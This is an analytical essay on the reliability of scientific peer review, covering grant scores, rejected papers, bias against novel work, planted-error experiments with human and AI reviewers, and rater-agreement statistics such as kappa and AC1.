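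Review scores are even less related to disruptiveness, a measure that uses the citation network to estimate how far a paper changed the direction of later work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two in ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. The most disruptive tenth included 9.5% of the 8,586 accepted papers and 10.3% of the 13,716 rejected ones. Range restriction can't explain this, because the comparison includes rejected papers. However, many of the papers are recent, and ICLR does not specifically ask reviewers to look for disruption.

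Journal referees in economics have a better record. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions to four leading journals with later citations and found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted them. Their analysis also allowed for publication itself raising citations. Journals give referees more time than conferences do, which may explain the better predictions, but economics and machine learning differ in too many other ways to tell.

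### A dispute over grants

The NIH gives each grant application it discusses a percentile score, so an application with a score of 10 is in the best 10% of those its committee reviewed. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared these scores with the publications and citations that resulted from 137,215 standard project grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, had on average 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

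Reviewers might get such a result just by favouring applicants with long publication lists. Li and Agha therefore compared applications from the same committee and year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. The difference in citations was 20% before they controlled for the applicant's record, and most of it remained afterwards.

The scores were best at predicting exceptional success. A score worse by one standard deviation went with 16% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of their year, and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Li and Agha found no sign that reviewers helped screen out work that few people would cite. Cortes and Lawrence concluded almost the opposite, although Li and Agha could study only applications strong enough to win funding.

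In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. They argued that only this range mattered, because the NIH now rarely funded grants with worse scores. Among these grants, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants scoring 2 or better did noticeably better than the rest, but even among those with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced work that nobody cited.

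These findings are largely compatible. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. Scores in the range they studied had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, equivalent to about 54 citations, but grants with the same score typically differed by about 605 citations. Dividing 54 by 605 gives a correlation of 0.09, and squaring that shows that scores explained just under 1% of the variation in citations. Scores therefore predict little about any one grant, but the average difference over many grants is still useful.

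Suppose the NIH could afford only half of the grants in that range. Choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about five points. Fang and colleagues' slope implies that this would yield about 48 more citations per grant, compared with an average of 291 per grant in Li and Agha's data. Li and Agha's estimate, which adjusts for field, year and the applicant's record, implies a gain of about 8%. People who accept these numbers could still reasonably disagree about whether the gain justifies the cost of ranking good applications.

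The two teams also looked at different parts of the distribution. Fang and colleagues tested how well scores separated grants with above-median citations from the rest, and got 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding some grants by lottery, Fang and Casadevall call the differences in median productivity trivial. Li and Agha found the largest effect among rare hits, which hardly affect a median. A funder that cares mainly about hits has more reason to use the scores than one that wants every grant to be moderately productive.

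Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the agency's reviews, thought that studies of funded grants could not show whether review scores predict later influence. In 2007 and 2008, 97% of funded applications had scores of 30 or better. The NIH had also chosen about 15% of its awards out of order, passing over applications with better scores. It often negotiated changes to proposals before funding them, so the research carried out in those cases was not exactly what reviewers had scored.

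Among the roughly 1% of grants in Li and Agha's data that were funded despite scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. This is more likely because NIH staff had chosen a few applications with merits the reviewers had missed than because reviewers generally gave better applications worse scores in that range.

### Citations as a stand-in for quality

A citation shows that a later author found a paper useful to mention. Lindner and Nakamura argue that authors often choose references to persuade readers, cite only a fraction of the relevant work, and favour striking positive results over equally relevant studies that found little. Reviewers who marked down an exciting but poorly controlled study would seem to have predicted its influence badly if it became famous. Citations also miss some influence, for example when a method becomes so familiar that people stop crediting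 its source.

Predicting citations is only part of a reviewer's job. Citations measure significance to some extent but are a poor guide to soundness, so a review score that gives soundness a lot of weight should correlate with citations less than a pure citation forecast would.

The mathematics of correlation leaves surprisingly wide limits here. Suppose that papers do have a single true quality, that scores have a correlation *s* with citations, and that citations have a correlation *c* with quality. The correlation between scores and quality can then be anywhere between

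sc − √((1 − s²)(1 − c²)) and sc + √((1 − s²)(1 − c²))

If *s* is 0.3, close to the whole-pool estimate for NeurIPS 2014, and *c* is 0.5, the limits are −0.68 and 0.98, so reviewers could be excellent judges of quality or could tend to give better papers lower scores. Even if *c* were 0.9, the limits would be −0.15 and 0.69.

Getting a single answer requires assuming that whatever drives citations besides quality is unrelated to the scores. The correlation between scores and quality would then be *s*/*c*, or 0.6 in the first case, a respectable result for the reviewers. But the assumption is doubtful, because reviewers and later authors are largely the same people. A fashion they share can raise both a paper's scores and its citations, which would make reviewers look better than they are. If reviewers resist a fashion that other researchers follow, they look worse than they are.

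Fame causes a similar difficulty. In the working-paper version of *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna compared papers that referees had rated equally and found that those by much-published authors got more citations. Referees may have been too hard on these authors, or readers may cite well-known names more than the work deserves, and we can't tell which from the citation counts.

Lindner and Nakamura thought that a proper test would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of applications, and no funder is likely to do that on a large scale. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment allows a less expensive, partial test. The conference published 99 papers that both committees had accepted and about 200 that only one had accepted. If the first group has attracted more citations, the extra approval carried some information about influence. Publication at NeurIPS couldn't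 explain the difference, because both groups were published at the same meeting.

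## Important work that was rejected

A journal can judge most papers sensibly and still reject the few that matter most. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a list of all submissions and must follow both the rejected and the accepted papers for years.

### Following the rejected papers

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004: Annals of Internal Medicine, the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and The Lancet. The journals accepted 62. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, and the remaining 189 either disappeared or changed radically.

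On average, the three journals chose well. The 62 accepted papers got more citations than the 757 rejected papers that were published elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. Among the rejected papers, those that editors had sent to reviewers got more citations than those they had rejected without review (desk rejection). But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them at the desk. They accepted the fifteenth, as Clancy notes in *What does peer review know*.

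Siler wondered whether the journals were afraid of unconventional research, but the numbers alone don't show that. The three journals published 62 of the 819 manuscripts that appeared anywhere, or 7.6%. If they had chosen those 62 at random, they would have published about one of the top 14 on average, and none of them about a third of the time. Desk rejections among the top 14 were also close to the general rate of more than 70%, which would mean 10 or 11 of any 14 submissions. The journals therefore showed no skill at picking out the very top papers and no particular hostility to them.

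The editors may not have been trying to identify papers that would be highly cited. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, responded to the study as executive editor of the BMJ, whose research editors look for work that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, not work they predict will be cited. Bloom also objected to blaming peer review for the 12 desk rejections, which editors made without consulting reviewers. Fiona Godlee, then the BMJ's editor-in-chief, said the journal might turn down an excellent biotechnology study, for example, because it falls outside the journal's clinical focus.

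A much larger study in ecology produced results more favorable to journals. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors where they had sent their papers before publication, and got usable answers about 10,580 manuscripts. Among rejected papers that moved to a less prominent journal, only 3.8% were later cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Journals were also less likely to reject papers whose later citations would have put them in the journal's top tenth. They were 23% as likely to desk-reject such a paper as an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review.

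These figures probably make the journals' decisions look better than they were. Most rejected papers are published somewhere less prominent, where fewer people see and cite them, so even an excellent one is unlikely to match the citations of papers in the journal that rejected it. Comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them reduces this problem. Papers that moved to a journal of similar standing got 16% fewer citations than the median paper there that had never been rejected. Yet 9.2% of all rejected papers reached the top tenth of the journal that published them, almost as many as would be expected by chance. Moving to a less competitive journal made that easier, but rejection still seems to be a better guide to the quality of typical papers than of exceptional ones.

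*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, a smaller study, found the same mixed result. Papers that the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation had rejected, and that later appeared in other journals, averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the journal's own articles. But the citation counts of the rejected papers had a standard deviation of 28.5, so some must have been cited far more than average.

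### What happened to the NeurIPS rejections

Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers rejected from NeurIPS 2014. Of these, 427 had appeared at another conference or in a journal, 177 were available only as preprints, and 76 were available only as online files with no sign of a venue.

Nine venues each published at least ten of the rejected papers, and Cortes and Lawrence consider all nine top-tier. They include the main conferences on machine learning and computer vision, and NeurIPS itself in later years. Together they published 246 of the 1,264 rejected papers, nearly a fifth.

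The most cited of the rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the 414 that NeurIPS accepted. Other rejected papers have hundreds or thousands. This comparison is more direct than the medical one, because the conference was trying to identify strong machine-learning papers and had at least three people review each submission. The data also come from the chairs' own records, so the rejections are certain.

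### Why famous rejections can't give an error rate

People more often argue about peer review with individual stories. A favourite example is Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces. *Is novel research worth doing* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the journal *Nature* rejected it for being "too removed from reality". The Spanish researcher Juan Miguel Campanario collected many such accounts, including some by Nobel laureates whose discoveries had met with resistance.

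Accounts of rejected work in machine learning can be inaccurate. According to a forum post, *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, ICLR reviewers in 2013 gave "strong reject" ratings to word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, and the same paper won a Test of Time Award from NeurIPS ten years later. But the award went to a paper that NeurIPS itself published in 2013, as The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023* reports. The post either treats two papers as one or leaves out that a leading conference accepted the paper within months of the rejection. In both cases, the story reflects much less badly on peer review than the post suggests.

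Even a carefully checked list of cases could not show how often reviewers make such mistakes. Suppose someone documents 50 famous papers that journals first rejected. If those journals accepted another 50 famous papers at the first attempt, they rejected half of the famous work they saw, but if they accepted 4,950, they rejected 1%. The list would be the same in both cases, because it leaves out the famous papers that the journals accepted at the first attempt.

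Such a list also leaves out the papers that were rightly rejected. Turning down confused manuscripts is most of what a selective journal does, but few people tell stories about it. Without those papers, readers can't judge the downside of a policy that would have accepted the famous one. An editor who accepted everything that seemed strange but exciting would have published Fermi's paper, along with a great deal of work that nobody remembers.

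A rejected idea can become famous only if somebody keeps working on it, so examples of important rejected work leave out the ideas that were abandoned. This omission makes peer review look better than it is. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite earlier work which found that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the research lines that funders reject. Nobody knows what those projects would have found. The follow-up studies also miss the value of abandoned work, since a manuscript that is never published collects few citations or none.

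The paper that became famous may also differ from the one that reviewers rejected. Authors often fix the problems that reviewers point out, so both the rejection and the later acceptance can be right. Paine and Fox accept that this could explain some of the 3.8% they counted as mistakes. Revision probably explains less of what happened after NeurIPS 2014. The largest group of papers that found a new venue, 72, went to AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline came six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. Authors who met that deadline had little time for new research.

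### How many of the best papers a useful filter rejects

Suppose a conference accepts 100 of the 400 papers it receives. Suppose also that 40 of the 400 are outstanding, and that the committee is twice as likely to accept each of these as if it chose at random. It then accepts 20 of the 40, along with 80 of the other 360.

This committee's decisions are useful to readers, because 20 of the 100 accepted papers are outstanding, compared with only 20 of the 300 rejected ones. An accepted paper is therefore three times as likely to be outstanding as a rejected one. But the committee still rejected half of the outstanding papers. A critic could write a long article about those 20 cases, but they wouldn't show that the conference should choose papers by lottery, which would have rejected 30 outstanding papers on average.

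The same calculation works for any strength of judgment. The table shows the results for a conference that accepts the top quarter of papers by score, if scores and later influence follow bell curves.

| Correlation between score and influence | Share of the most influential tenth rejected | Share of the most influential hundredth rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 75% | 75% |
| 0.29 | 57% | 46% |
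| 0.5 | 41% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 5% |

The second row uses the rough estimate for all NeurIPS submissions in 2014. With a correlation that low, we would expect the conference to reject about eight of its 17 most influential submissions, so it is not surprising that one rejected paper became more influential than nearly all of the accepted ones. Such cases would be rare only if conferences could predict influence much better than anyone has measured so far.

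The medical journals did worse than the second row would suggest, accepting none of the 14 most cited papers. They accepted a much smaller share of papers overall, but with a correlation of 0.29 they should still have accepted about three of the 14, and would have missed them all only about 3% of the time. The result is more striking because papers in these journals should also have gained some citations from the journals' prestige. Perhaps very high citation counts in medicine go to papers that clinical editors don't look for, such as those describing widely used methods.

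The simulated ICLR conferences rejected a smaller share of the top tenth of papers, partly because the simulations ranked them by reviewers' shared judgment rather than by later influence.

### Bad luck or a shared bias

The committee in the earlier example, which rejects half of 40 outstanding papers, might be tossing a coin for each one. Or it might be accepting the 20 that look familiar and rejecting the 20 that look strange. The results of the first conference would look the same in both cases, with 20 acceptances and 20 rejections.

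Random rejection and bias against unfamiliar work have different effects once authors resubmit. If every committee tosses coins, about 20 of 40 papers are rejected at the first conference, 10 are still unaccepted after the second, and 5 after the third. If every committee instead rejects the 20 papers that are unfamiliar, those 20 stay unaccepted however often they are resubmitted. Two coin-tossing committees judging the same 40 papers would disagree about half of them, while two biased committees would disagree about almost none. The biased committees would therefore score better in an experiment like the one at NeurIPS, even though they do more lasting damage.

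Resubmission makes up for many rejections, though slowly. In the ecology survey, papers rejected at least once went to 2.4 journals on average and took 478 days from first submission to publication. Each rejection added 234 days. None of the highly cited papers that the medical journals had rejected took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere, which Clancy finds fairly reassuring. Many papers rejected by NeurIPS also moved quickly to other strong conferences, so their rejections look more like bad luck than a field-wide prejudice.

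But all of this evidence comes from papers that were eventually published, so it wouldn't show a bias strong enough to keep certain work out of every journal. To look for such a bias, researchers need to see how judges treat unfamiliar work before anyone has selected it.

### An experiment with research proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran such a test at an American medical school. They helped organise a competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones, and received 150 short proposals. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

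Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical subject terms. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its terms that had never occurred together in PubMed, a database of life sciences research.

More novel proposals tended to get lower scores. A straight line fitted to the results falls by about 2.7 points between the least and the most novel proposal, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores. The line is only a rough summary, because scores rose with novelty at low levels of novelty, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

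Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores on average, but that these scores were no more spread out than those for other proposals. This suggests bias rather than bad luck. If the novel proposals had merely confused evaluators, some would have overrated them and others underrated them, so the scores would have spread out around an unchanged average.

Adding evaluators reduces random noise in the average score, but it can't correct a bias they share. After adjustment for differences between proposals and between evaluators, individual scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Averaging 14 scores, about the number each proposal received, reduces this noise to 0.45 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.17. But if every evaluator marks a proposal down by one point for being strange, the average is one point too low whether there are 14 evaluators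 or 100.

Choosing evaluators who know the subject better doesn't seem to help either. Experts and outsiders marked down novelty by similar amounts. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Because evaluators were assigned at random, Boudreau and colleagues can attribute this difference to expertise. They suggest that experts see more of a proposal's flaws.

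The finding on novelty is less secure than the one on expertise, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, the applicant's publications and much else, but they had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. The experiment also doesn't show which proposals would have succeeded. Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that the most novel ones were worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down. But they find it odd that the scores of novel proposals varied no more than those of other proposals, since risky projects should include more great successes as well as more failures.

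### Novel papers after publication

Published papers do have a later record. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined more than a million research articles from 2001. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of articles made any new combination. Articles that ranked in the top 1% of their field for novelty counted as highly novel.

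Highly novel papers were riskier but more likely to be very highly cited. Their citation counts over 14 years varied 15% more than those of comparable papers with no new combinations, and their odds of being in the most cited 1% were 40% higher. Their chance of reaching that group was still only about 1.4%, instead of 1%.

The novel papers had also appeared in journals with an impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) 18% lower than for comparable papers. This gap had a systematic cause, since random error by reviewers would have moved novel papers up the ranking of journals as often as down. The cause could have been reviewers and editors, or authors who expected a cool reception and submitted to lower-ranked journals from the start.

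Other researchers were slow to recognise the novel papers too. In the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Much of their success came from outside their own field, while journals usually look for reviewers within it. A committee that judged such a paper by its early reception among specialists would have underrated it.

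The study is weak evidence of bias in peer review because it includes only published papers, a problem that Teplitskiy and colleagues point out in research of this kind. If journals demand more from unfamiliar work, the novel papers they publish will be unusually good, and their high hit rate may reflect that extra selection rather than novelty itself. The result can also depend on what counts as novel. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to classify 15,322 articles in Nature Communications. Articles that were new only in their results got more citations than those that were new in theory, method and results together.

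Teplitskiy and colleagues avoided the first problem by also getting the records of rejected manuscripts. Their data covered 27,323 submissions to Cell, Cell Reports and 47 journals in the physical sciences. Like Wang and colleagues, they measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. The acceptance rate was 32% overall, and was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. Editors at Cell were also considerably more likely to send the most novel manuscripts out for review, the opposite of what Siler suspected at the medical journals.

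The same journals also favoured convention, and more strongly. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how conventional most of a paper's references were, and the most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth. Cell was an exception and preferred less conventional papers. A manuscript can score high on both novelty and convention by making a few surprising connections within otherwise familiar work, but papers that were unusual throughout did not have the same advantage.

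These findings don't necessarily contradict the experiment with proposals. Evaluators in that experiment also liked moderate novelty, and they had only an idea to judge. Sceptical reviewers of a finished paper can be shown evidence that the idea worked. Teplitskiy and colleagues take this explanation from earlier theoretical work. If it is right, a shared bias against unfamiliar research does most of its harm before a project has results. Resubmission is also least likely to repair the damage at that stage, because researchers who can't get money for a project often give it up.

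## The parts of reviewing that have a checkable answer

A reviewer can usually check in the methods section whether a clinical trial assigned its patients to treatments at random, but it may take years to find out whether an unfamiliar project will succeed. If reviewers disagree mainly because their questions are vague, they should do much better on specific questions like whether patients were randomised. Researchers test this by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report.

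### Errors planted at the BMJ

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues published an experiment in which they added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average.

The trial mainly tested whether anonymity affects reviewing. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses reviewers mentioned. But the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high among reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper. That result is only borderline significant, but if it is real, knowing the names changed reviewers' verdicts without changing how many problems they found.

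Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial at the same journal. They sent 607 reviewers three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They caught biased randomisation most often. In all three papers, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

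Editors usually consult more than one reviewer, which catches more errors but still misses many. If three reviewers each find 2.58 of nine equally obvious errors, working independently, they will find about 5.7 between them. A real panel would probably find fewer, because some errors are easier to find than others and reviewers will tend to report the same easy ones.

Trained reviewers at first found more major errors than a control group, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Training also made them more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review from 2016, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of reports, although the results varied a lot between trials. Adding a statistician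 to the reviewers looked more promising, but it had been tested in only two trials, each at a single journal.

Lack of time probably explains some of the missed errors, since reviewers in the BMJ trial spent a little under two hours on a paper. But reviewers also have to think to check for a problem. Most could presumably have said whether the randomisation was biased if an editor had asked. Statisticians may do better partly because they check this out of habit.

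### Errors planted for AI reviewers

With AI reviewers, it is easy to test whether telling a reviewer what to look for helps. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine-learning papers. The errors were mathematical mistakes (such as a flipped sign), inconsistent numbers, claims that the cited paper didn't support, and more general problems (such as an abstract that contradicted the results). Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered papers, along with clean copies that showed how often the systems raised false alarms. A panel of AI models judged whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these judgments, all for one paper, and agreed with 127.

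Three of the underlying models reviewed the papers with three sets of instructions. The shortest was little more than a request for a referee report. A 471-word version asked the model to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, and gave a brief example of each. The full version was nearly 6,000 words long. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found in the astrophysics papers. The figures in brackets show the share of its objections to clean copies that were clearly false.

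| Model | Request for a report | List of things to check | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |

Listing the things to check helped all three models, although Gemini's gain could have been due to chance. On the machine-learning papers, the list raised detection by 12 to 38 percentage points. But it also led to many more false alarms. The full instructions mostly prevented these on the astrophysics papers but did not prevent them on the machine-learning ones.

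Having the tools to check for errors was not enough to find them either. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and download papers. With the short request, it read the astrophysics papers without writing any scripts and found 28.8% of the errors. With the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and found 61.0%. But it never downloaded the cited papers, and it found only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, always retrieves cited papers, and it found 46.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered more of that literature.

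These rates can't be compared directly with the 29% of major errors that BMJ reviewers found in the first paper they were given. The BMJ errors were weaknesses in how a trial was designed or reported, whereas many of the errors planted for the AI systems were contradictions that a careful reader could find within the paper. The AI systems with longer instructions had also been told which kinds of error to look for.

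The systems often found different errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six systems or groups of systems on the astrophysics papers and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the errors they caught. For numerical errors, the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with full instructions was about 0.04. Claude Code found 91% of the 45 errors and Skepthical found 80%, so at that correlation the two together should miss only about one. For citation errors, the two together should miss about 40%, compared with the 53% that Skepthical missed by itself.

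When reviewers disagree about a question with a checkable answer, an editor can find out who is right. If one reviewer finds a flipped sign that three others missed, the editor can look at the equation and side with that reviewer. The editor can do little about a disagreement over significance except average the reviewers' opinions. Reviewers who make different mistakes are therefore especially useful for checkable questions, as long as someone has time to check their false alarms too.

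Mathematics produced the most false alarms. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those to clean machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections. The models may be worse at mathematics than at spotting general problems, but it is also much easier to refute a mathematical objection than an objection that a discussion section is too optimistic.

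### Rating one criticism at a time

Planted errors may not resemble the problems in ordinary papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, instead asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI systems. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels. For criticisms that were at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

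The scientists thought most of the criticisms were correct. The average was 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper, 79% for the one they rated worst, and 82% to 86% for the three AI systems. The AI systems' correct criticisms were more significant on average than those of the best human reviewers.

Some of the AI systems' mistakes were easy to demonstrate. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, and the scientist who rated the criticism could point to the lines where the authors had done so. Other cases were less clear-cut, because whether a criticism is correct can depend on what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle-physics paper from CERN did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated that criticism agreed that the details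 were missing but called it irrelevant, because the collaboration keeps such information internal and nobody in the field expects authors to publish it.

Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's report on the same paper. The other reviewer had commented on the same part of the paper for 43.8% of the criticisms. Since most of the criticisms were correct, reviewers often disagree because they notice different real problems.

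The AI systems in this study repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did. Of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviews. Kim and colleagues limited each AI system to five criticisms per paper, so all three tended to choose the most prominent problems. The planted-error benchmark set a different task, and its varied detections need not conflict with this result, because systems that agree about prominent problems could still miss different small errors.

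### High agreement and low kappa

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 criticisms. The two raters agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time and on its significance 59.9% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was similar for both, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance, so the gap in raw agreement doesn't show that correctness is much easier to judge.

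Kappa is low for correctness because the raters called nearly everything correct. Both called 743 of the 908 criticisms correct, both called about 36 incorrect, and they split on about 129. Overall, 89% of their ratings were "correct". Two people guessing at that rate would agree on 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of the criticisms. That leaves little room for improvement on chance:

κ = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28

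If only half of the ratings had been "correct", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85.8% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, find that this effect, known as the kappa paradox, becomes noticeable once one answer applies to more than about 60% of cases.

They recommend a different measure, AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. It uses the same formula but makes a much smaller allowance for chance. With two possible answers, the allowance is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of ratings that give one of them. For correctness that is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.20, so

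AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82

As one answer becomes more common, the allowance for chance agreement rises in kappa and falls in AC1. The table also gives both measures for the committees in the second NeurIPS experiment, with AC1 calculated from the published counts.

| Judgment | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
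| Is there enough evidence for it? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Should NeurIPS 2021 accept this paper? | 77.0% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Measured by AC1, scientists' agreement about correctness is far higher than their agreement about significance, and higher than NeurIPS committees' agreement about papers. Measured by kappa, it is slightly lower than both. Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 and call the 0.82 "almost perfect", a label from a scale that other researchers devised for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, because values of the two measures are not comparable.

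A low kappa can reflect a real problem with the ratings, not just an artefact. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify the designs of 57 clinical trials, most of which used a standard parallel-group design. Kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. They prefer AC1, but they also mention that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the rarer designs. The low kappa reflected this weakness, which the high AC1 mostly hid.

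When one of Kim and colleagues' raters called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, but when one called it incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Although 36% is well above the 11% expected from guessing, an author who dismisses a reviewer's objection as mistaken has a good chance of finding that a second expert disagrees.

Raters can be quite accurate and still produce this pattern. Suppose every criticism is either correct or incorrect, and each rater independently judges 92% of each kind correctly. To match the counts, about 4% of the criticisms would have to be incorrect. The raters would identify nearly all of those, but they would also reject 8% of the far more numerous correct ones, so about two thirds of their "incorrect" verdicts would be mistakes. Anyone looking for rare errors has this problem, including a reviewer checking a long proof that is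 almost certainly sound.

High agreement can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Kim and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the scientists as raters. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human ratings of correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists matched each other. But a program that called every criticism correct would match a randomly chosen rater 89% of the time.

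The study's best evidence that definite questions help comes from comparing human and AI criticisms. When one rater called a human reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 20% of the time, compared with about 54% for AI criticisms. Kappa was 0.12 for human criticisms and 0.47 for AI ones. The AI systems had to state each objection separately and quote the passages it was based on, so a rater could check them. Many of their mistakes were also claims that the paper had left something out, which a rater could disprove by finding it. Kim and colleagues did not deliberately vary the format, so either the format or the kind of mistake could explain the higher agreement.

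### Journals that review only for soundness

Journals such as PLOS ONE review only for soundness, so their reviewers don't have to weigh a paper's significance. This should remove one source of disagreement, but direct evidence that these reviewers agree more than reviewers elsewhere is hard to find.

The experiments with individual criticisms suggest that the improvement would be modest. Two reviewers who consider only soundness still have to notice the same problems to agree, and the reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study usually noticed different ones. The BMJ reviewers missed about 70% of the major methodological errors in their test papers, which are the kind a soundness-only journal needs its reviewers to catch.

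Decisions at such a journal could look much more consistent even if its reviewers judged no better. Suppose a journal accepts 80% of submissions and its decisions have the same kappa as those at NeurIPS in 2021, 0.34. A second set of reviewers would then reject only about 13% of the accepted papers, compared with about half at NeurIPS. The difference comes entirely from the acceptance rate. To find out whether reviewers agree more about soundness, a journal could send the same papers to four groups of reviewers, ask two groups about soundness alone and the other two for an overall verdict, and compare the agreement within each pair at the same acceptance rate.

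A clearer advantage of soundness-only review is that readers know what an acceptance is supposed to mean. If a PLOS ONE paper turns out to have a fatal error, the reviewers missed something, whereas it is often unclear whether anyone made a mistake when NeurIPS accepts a paper that proves unimportant.

### Waiting for a replication

Reviewers can't know whether an experimental result will replicate, but researchers have asked people to predict this. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The forecasters answered surveys and traded in prediction markets, where the price of a contract reflects how likely traders think a replication is to succeed.

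Roughly half of the findings replicated, and the markets were right about 73% of all the findings. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and average survey answers at 0.56, so trading added little to simply asking people. Both correlations are well above the estimated 0.29 between review scores and later citations at NeurIPS in 2014. Many forecasters answered one definite question about each finding, whereas a conference paper gets three or four reviewers who must consider everything at once. The comparison does not show whether the number of people or the definite question mattered more.

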